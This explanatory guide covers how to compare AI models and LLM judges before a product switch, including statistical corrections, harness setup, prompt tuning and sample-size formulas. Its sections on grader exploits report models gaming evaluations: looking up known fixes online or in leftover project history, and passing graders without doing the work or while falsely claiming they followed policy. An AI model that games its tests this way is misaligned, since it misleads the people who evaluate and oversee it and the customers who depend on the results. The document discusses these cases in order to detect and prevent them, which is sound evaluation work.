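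Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several parts. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately, and the partial score helps the team see where the agent breaks down. But partial credit can rank a model that never issues a refund above one that usually does. Suppose each refund task has four equally weighted steps, the last being the refund itself. A model that always completes only the first three scores 75%, while one that completes all four on 70% of tasks and none on the rest scores 70%. The team should therefore report the full pass rate beside the partial score.

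Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't invent a reason. The team shouldn't quietly drop these cases, which a person can grade instead. If a judge passes 760 of 1,000 attempts, fails 190 and answers "Unknown" for 50, the pass rate could be anywhere from 76% to 81%, even if all its other verdicts are right.

### Side-by-side judging

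In pairwise judging, the judge compares two models' replies to the same request and picks the better one. Judges can favour whichever reply comes first, so the team should run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, used this method to compare versions of their Tamil-language chat model on 100 prompts. They counted each judgment for the new version as +1, each judgment for the old one as −1 and each tie as 0. The new version came out 30 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 14.5 to 45 points. (A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time.)

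The better of two replies may still be bad. On a separate set of 50 prompts, the judge assessed each reply on its own and found 25 usable from one version and 24 from the other. Most of the verdicts against the new version cited factual errors. Kumaresan and colleagues think their training did more to improve how the model answers than to improve its factual knowledge. A shop that relied only on side-by-side judging could end up with an agent that is more polite but still gives the wrong refund deadline.

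### Verdicts that change on a second reading

The same project shows how much a judge's grades can vary between runs. The judge model, Kimi K3, graded the same file of 100 replies four times and marked 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them as usable. The team had set its temperature to 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness.

Thirteen verdicts changed between the first two passes, all on borderline replies. Based on the totals, twelve must have gone from usable to unusable and one the other way. If the first pass had graded the incumbent and the second the candidate, the candidate would have looked 11 points worse even if their replies were identical. Kumaresan and colleagues now average several passes and compare models only when the judge has graded them together.

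A team can measure this noise with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran such tests on two small open models and found that most of the noise came from the models, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge would. The Tamil replies were fixed, so all the variation in their grades came from the judge. Kaplan's judge sorted answers into a few defined categories, such as refusing or complying, which is probably easier than deciding whether a reply is usable. A team can find out whether its own noise comes mostly from the judge or the model by grading one saved set of attempts twice, then running the model again and grading the new attempts.

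### Checking the judge against experts

Averaging several passes reduces noise but not bias, which is a consistent tendency to err in one direction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reviews research that found judges tend to favour long answers, confident answers and answers from their own model. A team needs expert labels to measure a judge's bias.

Suppose the shop's candidate has made 1,200 attempts. The team picks 200 at random, because picking the most interesting ones would only show how the judge performs on interesting attempts. Two support workers mark each of the 200 as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdict, then settle their disagreements. The team can't also use these 200 to improve the judge. Arawjo warns that even reading through the cases where the judge and the workers disagree, then rewording the judge's prompt, makes the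 judge look more accurate on the labelled attempts than it is on the rest.

The results might look like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say good | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Experts say bad | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 176 attempts, or 88%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed everything would agree with them on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

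κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if the judge assigned its passes at random. Here it is 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.24 = 65.6%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Arawjo advises aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61, labeled "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale, and abandoning the judge if kappa is below 0.41.

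A high kappa doesn't make the judge's raw scores safe to compare. In one of Arawjo's simulations, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 gave a false-positive rate of about 37% in tests designed to have a rate of 5%. Kappa measures how often the judge disagrees with the experts, but not whether those disagreements favour one model, which can bias the comparison.

The same thing happened with real data. Arawjo had six judges score 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and averaged their scores. These averages agreed with trained human raters' scores at a kappa of 0.66. The judges' scores differed between topics by an amount that chance would produce only about twice in 10,000 tries, but the human scores showed no significant difference. The judges had been slightly generous to essays on one topic and slightly harsh on another.

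The judge's sensitivity and specificity are more useful than kappa for correcting a score. Sensitivity is the share of good attempts that the judge passes, here 144 of 160, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad attempts that it fails, here 32 of 40, or 80%, so it passes the other 20%.

### Correcting the pass rate

The judge also grades the other 1,000 attempts and passes 76% of them. If 800 of those attempts are really good, the judge passes 720 of them, plus 40 of the 200 bad ones, which makes 760. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests works backwards from the judge's figure:

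true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 80%

This judge understates true pass rates above 67% and overstates those below. A model that truly passes 60% of attempts would score 62%, so the judge would show a gap of 14 points between the two models when the real gap is 20. The 0.70 in the denominator is the fraction of a real difference that appears in the judge's scores. For a judge that guesses, this fraction is zero and the formula can't be used. When the fraction is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

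*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula in simulations with 1,000 answers and 200 labels. For most true pass rates, intervals calculated from the raw scores almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The paper also tested the formula on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The correction removed most of the bias from a judge's estimates of six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

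### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction skips the error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, and a growing body of work applies it to AI evaluation, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. It takes the average gap between the experts and the judge on the labelled attempts and adds it to the judge's score on the rest:

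estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled attempts + (experts' rate − judge's rate, both on labelled attempts)

= 76% + (80% − 76%) = 80%

The method also works for scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' labels and decides how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

estimate = experts' rate on labelled attempts + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled attempts − judge's rate on labelled attempts)

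When λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and when λ is 1, the result is the same as in the simpler version. The team calculates the λ that leaves the least uncertainty. This λ is low for a poor judge and higher for a good one.

Every method gives 80% in the shop's example, but they differ in precision. The variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and in Lee and colleagues' paper give these 95% intervals:

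| Method | Estimate | Margin either side |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' 200 labels, no judge | 80% | 5.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 80% | 7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | 5.5 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.51) | 80% | 4.4 points |

Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate here than using the expert labels alone. PPI++ gives a more precise one, equivalent to using about 312 expert labels without the judge. The judge's 1,000 verdicts therefore add as much precision as about 112 extra expert labels.

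Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated a random tenth of the votes as labelled and repeated the test 1,000 times. PPI++ gave 90% intervals averaging 27 to 30 points wide. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals of 76 to 96 points, which rule out almost nothing. But the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would have given an interval of roughly 25 points, so judges this weak seem to have added nothing.

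Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the sensitivity and specificity correction. None of the seven judges they tried on Arena beat using the same labels for direct human evaluation, though one did on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Arena is a hard test for a judge because each vote reflects one person's taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with only 68% of human preferences in about 55,000 comparisons, and therefore filters out comparisons where the judge is likely to be wrong. Experts and a judge should agree more often on whether a refund followed a written policy.

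The older sensitivity and specificity formula can still be accurate when the labeled attempts have a different share of good ones than the attempts being scored, unlike prediction-powered inference. Suppose the shop's experts label 100 good attempts and 100 bad ones, instead of a random sample. The judge passes 90 of the good and 20 of the bad, or 55% overall, against the experts' 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that five-point difference from the judge's 76% and give 71%, which is nine points too low. The older formula still gives 80%, because it uses the error rates on good and bad attempts separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it because teams often reuse labels from an older set of answers with a different share of good ones. It works only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

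Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each model and does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work, but not to tell two similar models apart. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

### Why each model needs its own labels

Attempts from both models need to be labeled, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both truly pass 80%. The judge grades the incumbent with the error rates in the table above, so the incumbent scores 76%. Because of the candidate's style, the judge passes 95% of its good attempts and 40% of its bad ones, so the candidate scores 84%.

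If the team corrects the candidate's score with the incumbent's error rates, it gets (0.84 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 91%, which widens the false lead from 8 points to 11. Prediction-powered inference with the incumbent's gap gives 88%, which leaves the false lead at 8 points. With labels for the candidate's own attempts, both methods give 80%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. The test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark with an answer key, so the true scores were known. Google's Gemma 3 12B beat Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 points according to the answer key. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared labels widened the gap to 33 points. With a second judge, the correction widened Gemma's deficit from 11.5 points to 22. Both judges graded Gemma's answers much less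 accurately than Qwen's.

Separate labels helped, but they couldn't fully correct for such inaccurate judges. With them, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 13 to 15 points, when its true lead was 4.8. On maths questions, where the two models were almost tied, PPI++ with separate labels came within about a point of the true difference, while the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. The judges' accuracy on those questions didn't clearly differ between the two models, so similar error rates don't show that sharing labels is safe. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when those rates are high or far apart.

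A new prompt can cause the same problem as a new model. In an example Arawjo built with synthetic data, a prompt for plainer writing improved an agent's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened it. The judge was biased toward longer feedback and scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. Fifteen expert labels for each version were enough to correct the estimate to a gain of 1.43 points. Arawjo chose the size of the bias so that it would almost cancel the gain.

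Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. Equal biases are more plausible for two versions of one model than for models from two companies. Even if the biases are equal, the judge in the shop's example would shrink a 20-point gap to 14.

### Reading transcripts

Experts can also find faults in the code graders and the tasks, which statistically correcting the judge would not fix. In CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, agents must use the code and data from scientific papers to reproduce their results. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, behind the older Opus 4.1 at 51%, but its score is now 95%.

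*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the benchmark's developers, separates the causes of the 53-point increase. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the model in Anthropic's Claude Code harness instead of the benchmark's own, and the score rose from 42% to 78%. He also found faults in the grading. The developers checked the answers to eight tasks by hand, marked them all correct and removed a ninth task that had become impossible, which brought the score to 95%. The change of harness therefore accounts for 36 points, and the grading and task fixes for the other 17. The benchmark's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now carries a notice about both changes.

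The main grading fault came from the range of answers the grader accepted. The developers had run each task three times and set the range by how much their own results varied. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, and the grader rejected tiny rounding differences. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 when the grader expected 96.124991… Other questions had more than one reasonable reading, and the grader accepted only one.

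These faults hardly mattered when the developers built the benchmark, because the best agents scored about 20%. Stronger agents solved more tasks, sometimes by methods the developers hadn't expected, and the grader marked those solutions wrong. Grading faults can therefore lower a strong candidate's score more than the score of the weaker model it might replace.

A transcript is the complete record of an attempt, including the agent's messages, its use of tools and the results. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. For each failure, the reader decides whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a good answer. If two models are being compared, it is sensible to start with the tasks that one passed and the other failed, since these determine the difference between their scores. The team should read both models' failures,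 because correcting grading errors only for the candidate model can only raise its score relative to the other's.

### Models that exploit graders

The team should read some passing attempts too, because an agent can satisfy a grader without doing the work. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the project history left by earlier attempts. Some graders are loose enough to pass an agent that hasn't tried to exploit them. TauBench, the predecessor of τ2-bench, counted empty responses as successes.

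If the grader checks only whether the ticket is closed, the shop's agent might close it without helping the customer. The agent's reply might also include a false claim that it followed the refund policy, and a judge given only the reply might accept it. The judge should also have access to the database and the policy.

Cognition looks for such loopholes before it accepts a task. The task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer trying to get a wrong solution past the graders, and Cognition's own agent, Devin, looks for further tricks. The author also writes a valid but unusual solution, which should pass, and four solutions of different quality, to check that the scores spread out as intended. By Cognition's own analysis, its graders have a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Its task authors spend more than 40 hours on each task, and few companies could spend that much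 time.

A shop can do a simpler version in an afternoon. Running the graders on the untouched starting state already shows whether an agent could pass by doing nothing. The shop can also run two fake agents through the suite. One refunds every customer, so it should fail every task where the customer isn't entitled to a refund. The other announces refunds without issuing them, so it should fail every task where the customer is entitled to one. If either passes a task it should fail, the shop should fix the grader and regrade both models' saved attempts, since either model may have used the same loophole.

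## How closely must the test setup match the live product?

Even with good tasks and graders, a score from one harness may not hold in another. GPT-5.3 Codex led GLM-5 by 21.1 points on Terminal-Bench in the scores that OpenAI and Zhipu AI published for their own models. In Cursor's harness, the lead was 5.2 points, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

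Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because most published comparisons run each combination only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and found that no harness was best for every model. They also repeated some runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

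A few combinations did show large effects, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points. The model's replies sometimes hit the output limit, and OpenCode didn't let it continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led one of its rivals by 14 points. A team therefore can't assume that its harness affects the incumbent and the candidate equally. For example, if the shop's harness cuts off long replies, it may often interrupt a wordy candidate but never a terse incumbent.

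### What has to match

The suite should use the live product's system prompt, tools, context handling, reasoning effort, time and token limits, retries and safety filters. (Context handling is how the harness decides which earlier messages the model still sees.)

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product's setup. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Later that month, it shipped a bug in the harness. The harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it kept doing so at every turn, so the model lost the record of why it was doing things. In April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep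 its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss from the lower effort setting, and weeks of testing had found no problem with the new prompt line. A broader set of tests later showed that the prompt line caused a 3% drop. The context bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, so a suite that starts every task with a fresh conversation would miss it. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of an internal one.

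Token limits can change which model scores best. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models on three benchmarks, and the best model on each depended on the token limit. On a set of graduate-level science questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B reached the limit before finishing 59.7% of its answers. A team that tests with a lower limit than its product uses may reject a model that its users would have preferred.

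Retries matter most for agents that use many tools. Suppose the shop's order lookup times out 4% of the time and the agent makes five lookups per conversation. Without retries, 18% of conversations have at least one failed lookup. If the live harness retries each lookup once, and timeouts are independent, fewer than 1% do. The test may also have to use simulated copies of the tools, and *Building an internal agent* attributes some of its unreliable results to sloppy copies.

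According to OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, models from GPT-6.2 onwards lose access to their earlier reasoning if the harness edits earlier messages, which can make answers worse. A harness that trims old messages to save money might therefore worsen a new model's answers even though it never affected the old model's.

Providers' safety filters can also change a score. When Cursor ran Terminal-Bench, filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored those tasks as zero. That score is right for a team if the filters would block the same requests from its customers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters blocked some test prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A team testing such a model should record which model answered each request. It should count the weaker model's answers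 if customers would get them too, but not attribute them to the model being tested.

### Running a copy of the live product

The surest way to match all these settings is to test with the production software itself. For each evaluation, Cursor runs its production server software and the client that developers use, both pinned to versions that can't change during the test. Each attempt gets its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and a proxy controls what the agent can reach on the internet.

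If a team doesn't pin the harness version, testing the current model on Monday and the candidate on Friday may compare two harnesses as well as two models. Popular coding harnesses get more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. The shop could save a numbered copy of its agent's code, prompts and settings, run both models on it, and record the number beside the scores. It should make a new copy when the live product changes, or the suite will test a harness that no customer uses.

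### Starting every attempt clean

The test copy must differ from the live product in one respect, because testers need to be able to reset it between attempts. Suppose the first attempt at the kettle task issues the refund and nobody restores the database. The second attempt starts with the refund already in place, and a grader that checks only the database will pass an agent that does nothing. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every attempt, because leftover files and cached data can also make attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

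In coding tasks, agents may also look up the answer in the project's git history (its record of saved changes) or on the public web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing agent judged that the model had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts, usually on the web.

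Cursor then built a stricter harness. It deletes the git history before the agent starts, restores it for grading, and blocks internet access except to approved sources of software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The stricter harness also reversed some rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 had led the older Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points, but it trailed by 4.5 when neither could look up the fix. Some of the lost points may have come from legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so the drop doesn't measure cheating exactly.

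Jain argues that suites built from private code can leave normal tools switched on, because their answers aren't on the web. But the answers may still be on the company's own network, where an agent with access to the ticket system or the current code could find them.

### Memory and time limits

Even the size of the test machine can change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a 2026 study by Gian Segato, began when the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test system. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any attempt that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes.

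Segato ran the same Claude model on the same tasks in the same harness under six resource settings, from the strict recommended amount to no limit at all:

| Resources | Attempts lost to system errors | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while system errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The agent used the extra memory for approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models first install a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits before they have written any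 code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Segato saw an effect in the same direction in several Anthropic models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously. He suggests being sceptical of leaderboard leads under 3 points until the setups are known to match.

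A small test machine favours the model that writes code that uses few resources, even if both models run on the same machine. A team should therefore test under the limits its product has. If the live agent runs in two gigabytes of memory, a model that keeps running out is a worse choice for that product.

Attempts that share a machine can also fail together. If twenty run on one server and it runs out of memory, the suite may record twenty failures that show only that the server was too small. Time of day may also affect results. Anthropic has noticed pass rates shifting with it, probably because its models respond more slowly at busy hours, though it hasn't measured the effect. Alternating the current model's attempts with the candidate's would spread any slowdown more evenly across both.

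The team also needs a rule for failures that aren't clearly the model's fault. Liu and Han exclude attempts that fail because of faults in the test system, but count those that hit a step, time, context or output limit. This works if someone checks the cause of each crash. A model can cause a crash by filling the memory with unnecessary packages, and excluding that attempt would inflate the model's score.

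### A nine-point gain that mostly disappeared

A fault in the test harness can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Marius Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, was testing a newer model as a data analyst, and it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, which draws on a talk he gave, he was about to send the result to Anthropic's researchers as evidence of a real improvement, but he read the transcripts first.

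The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries. A LIMIT clause caps the number of rows a query returns and is often a sensible precaution. Here it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness that the older model kept running into. When Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the newer model's gain disappeared.

Arize doesn't say what the defect was or how many points were left. A harness that mishandled very large results would fit the description. Both models used the same harness, but the defect penalised only the model whose behaviour triggered it, so identical setups wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

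The right response to such a gain depends on whether the live product has the same defect. If only the test harness has it, customers would never see the improvement. If the product has it too, customers would get better answers from the new model, but they would get most of that benefit if the team fixed the defect and kept the old model.

### Prompts written for the incumbent

A test setup that copies the live product also copies its prompt, which engineers may have spent months fitting to the incumbent model. Suppose the shop's incumbent used to misread delivery dates, so the prompt tells it to look up every order twice. A candidate that reads dates correctly will still follow that instruction, waste turns and sometimes hit the ten-turn limit before issuing the refund.

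The choice of prompt can change which model scores higher. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with five kinds of prompt. On medical calculations, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points under the standard prompt. With each model's best prompt, Claude led by 0.6 points. Most of Claude's improvement came from asking it to reason step by step, which o3 Mini already did without being asked.

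Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues at the software company SAP tuned prompts separately for five models on three public datasets and five internal ones (*Optimization before Evaluation*, 2026). They compared the models' rankings before and after tuning using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (reversed), and found an average of 0.23. Tuning hardly changed the order for routing requests to the right part of a digital assistant (0.95), but for answering questions as a product consultant, it reversed more pairs of models than it preserved (−0.40). Chance may account for some of the reordering, because the researchers tuned each prompt only once and, with only five models, swapping one pair changes tau by about 0.2.

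A company's live prompt has usually been tuned for one of the models being compared, but neither experiment began with such a prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) comes closer, since it gave each of 11 models the prompts tuned for the other ten. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% from the models' earlier accuracy. A prompt tuned for another model sometimes helps. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%.

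The handicap was also small in a real migration. Verint runs a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, and it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku before the model was withdrawn. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, tested the candidates on Haiku's prompt, and most of those that could produce the required format still answered more questions correctly than Haiku. The team then tried five rewritten prompts on one candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but none was clearly better than the original on both test sets.

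Haiku was an old, small model, so the newer ones could beat it even with a prompt that didn't suit them. Losing a few points to an unsuitable prompt matters more when the current model is nearly as good as the candidate. Format problems can matter even more. Qwen3-32B at first struggled to produce the XML that Verint's product needs, but a few examples in the prompt fixed this, and the model became Verint's main replacement.

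OpenAI's advice on adapting prompts has varied from model to model. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* tells developers whose prompts are already short and clear to change only the model's name. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI told developers to start again from the smallest prompt that works, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* warns against rewriting a working prompt wholesale and recommends small edits to fix specific failures.

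### Two tests for two decisions

A team can run the candidate model in the existing setup, changing only what the model needs in order to work at all, such as the output format. This test takes little work and predicts what would happen if the company switched models immediately. A win is strong evidence for the candidate because the prompt was written for its rival, but a loss may only mean that the candidate needs a different prompt.

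The other test gives both models the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, such as two days of an engineer's time or twenty prompt revisions per model. The engineer tunes the prompts on a separate set of tasks, so that neither is fitted to the suite, then freezes both and runs the suite. This test shows which model the company should build on if it is willing to do the tuning.

The shop's results might look like this:

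| | Current prompt | After two days' tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 84% | 86% |
| Candidate | 81% | 90% |

The shop shouldn't switch tonight, because the candidate would do 3 points worse. If the differences are larger than chance would produce, the shop should consider spending the two days on tuning, after which the candidate leads by 4 points. A team that tuned only the candidate would compare 90% with 84% and report a 6-point gain, although tuning the incumbent would have gained 2 of those points.

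Equal tuning budgets don't fully remove the incumbent's advantage, since its prompt already reflects months of work. Letting the engineer start the candidate from either the current prompt or a minimal one reduces that advantage. When the provider is withdrawing the incumbent, as at Verint, the team has no reason to tune it and can divide the whole budget equally among the candidates.

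## How many tasks does a comparison need?

Suppose the shop's agent passes 160 of 200 tasks, or 80%. Another 200 requests from the same queue would have produced a slightly different score, because some would have been easier or harder. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For one model with one attempt per task, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a score of 80%:

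| Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78% to 82% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

The formula is old, but language model developers rarely reported error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged them to. Much later work starts from that paper. It treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger pool. This suits the shop, which will use the model on next month's requests, not the 200 it has already collected. If a team cared only about the tasks in its suite, the choice of tasks would add no error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that only the model's variation between attempts would matter in that case.

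### Two models on the same tasks

The candidate passes 170 of the same 200 tasks, or 85%. If the two models had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be √(2.8² + 2.5²) = 3.8 points. Part of that error comes from chance differences in how hard the sampled tasks are. When both models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so most of the effect cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other.

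To benefit from this, the team has to compare the results task by task:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Incumbent fails | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The team scores each task +1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 if both get the same result. The average of these scores is the difference between the models, δ, here 5 points. The average of their squares is the share of tasks on which the models disagree, d, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

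standard error of the difference = √((d − δ²) / n) = √((0.20 − 0.0025) / 200) = 3.1 points

The 95% interval runs from 1 point worse to 11 points better, so the shop can't yet be confident that the candidate is an improvement.

The 160 tasks on which the models got the same result give no information about which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 40 disagreements and treats them like coin tosses. Two equally good models would split them at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for calling a difference significant.

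Models with the same two scores might have disagreed on only 20 tasks, with the candidate passing 15 of them and the other model passing 5. The interval would then run from 1 to 9 points better, and the shop would have good evidence for the candidate. A paired comparison therefore needs each model's result on every task, not just the two overall pass rates. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) compared a model with a rival that scored 2.5 points higher on 764 test items. Imam didn't have the rival's result on each item and could run only an unpaired test. The test found no significant difference, and Imam treated that result as only indicative.

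Pairing can reduce the number of tasks a comparison needs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

### From a difference to a number of tasks

Before writing tasks, the team should choose δ, the smallest difference between models that would change its decision. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models.

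A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the formula for the standard error and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

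where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. If the models disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point difference takes

7.85 × (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 150 tasks

and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740. With one attempt per task, a lead like Composer 2's 3.1 points over Opus 4.6 on CursorBench would need about 1,600.

An exact calculation gives nearly the same answer for the 10-point case. In 150 tasks, the models would disagree on about 30, and the better one would win those by about 3 to 1. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups of people fairly, calculates that detecting a 3-to-1 split takes about 30 disagreements.

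Miller gives a more general formula that also covers repeated attempts. In one example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example assumes that a model gets the same score on a question every time. Agents' scores usually vary between attempts, which is one reason the shop would need more questions.

Standard calculators can give the wrong number of tasks, because many assume that each model attempts its own set. Multiplying the answer by one minus the correlation between the models' results may not correct this. In Kotawala's example, where one model passes 65% of tasks and the other 60%, this adjustment gives 515 tasks with three of the five formulas and tools tested, but the correct number is 1,028.

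### How often two models disagree

To use the formula, the shop has to estimate d before it runs the comparison. Its last comparison is the best guide, if it saved the result for each task. Otherwise, it can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p). For two similar models that pass about 80% of tasks, that means d is about 16%. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on 32% of tasks.

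Closely related models disagree less, though still more than one would guess from their scores. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The typical pair disagreed on 12% of questions, and the middle half of pairs on between 6.4% and 22.5%. The two models had identical overall scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly. Models from different companies probably disagree more than a model and its compressed copy, so 12% would be an optimistic planning value for most switches.

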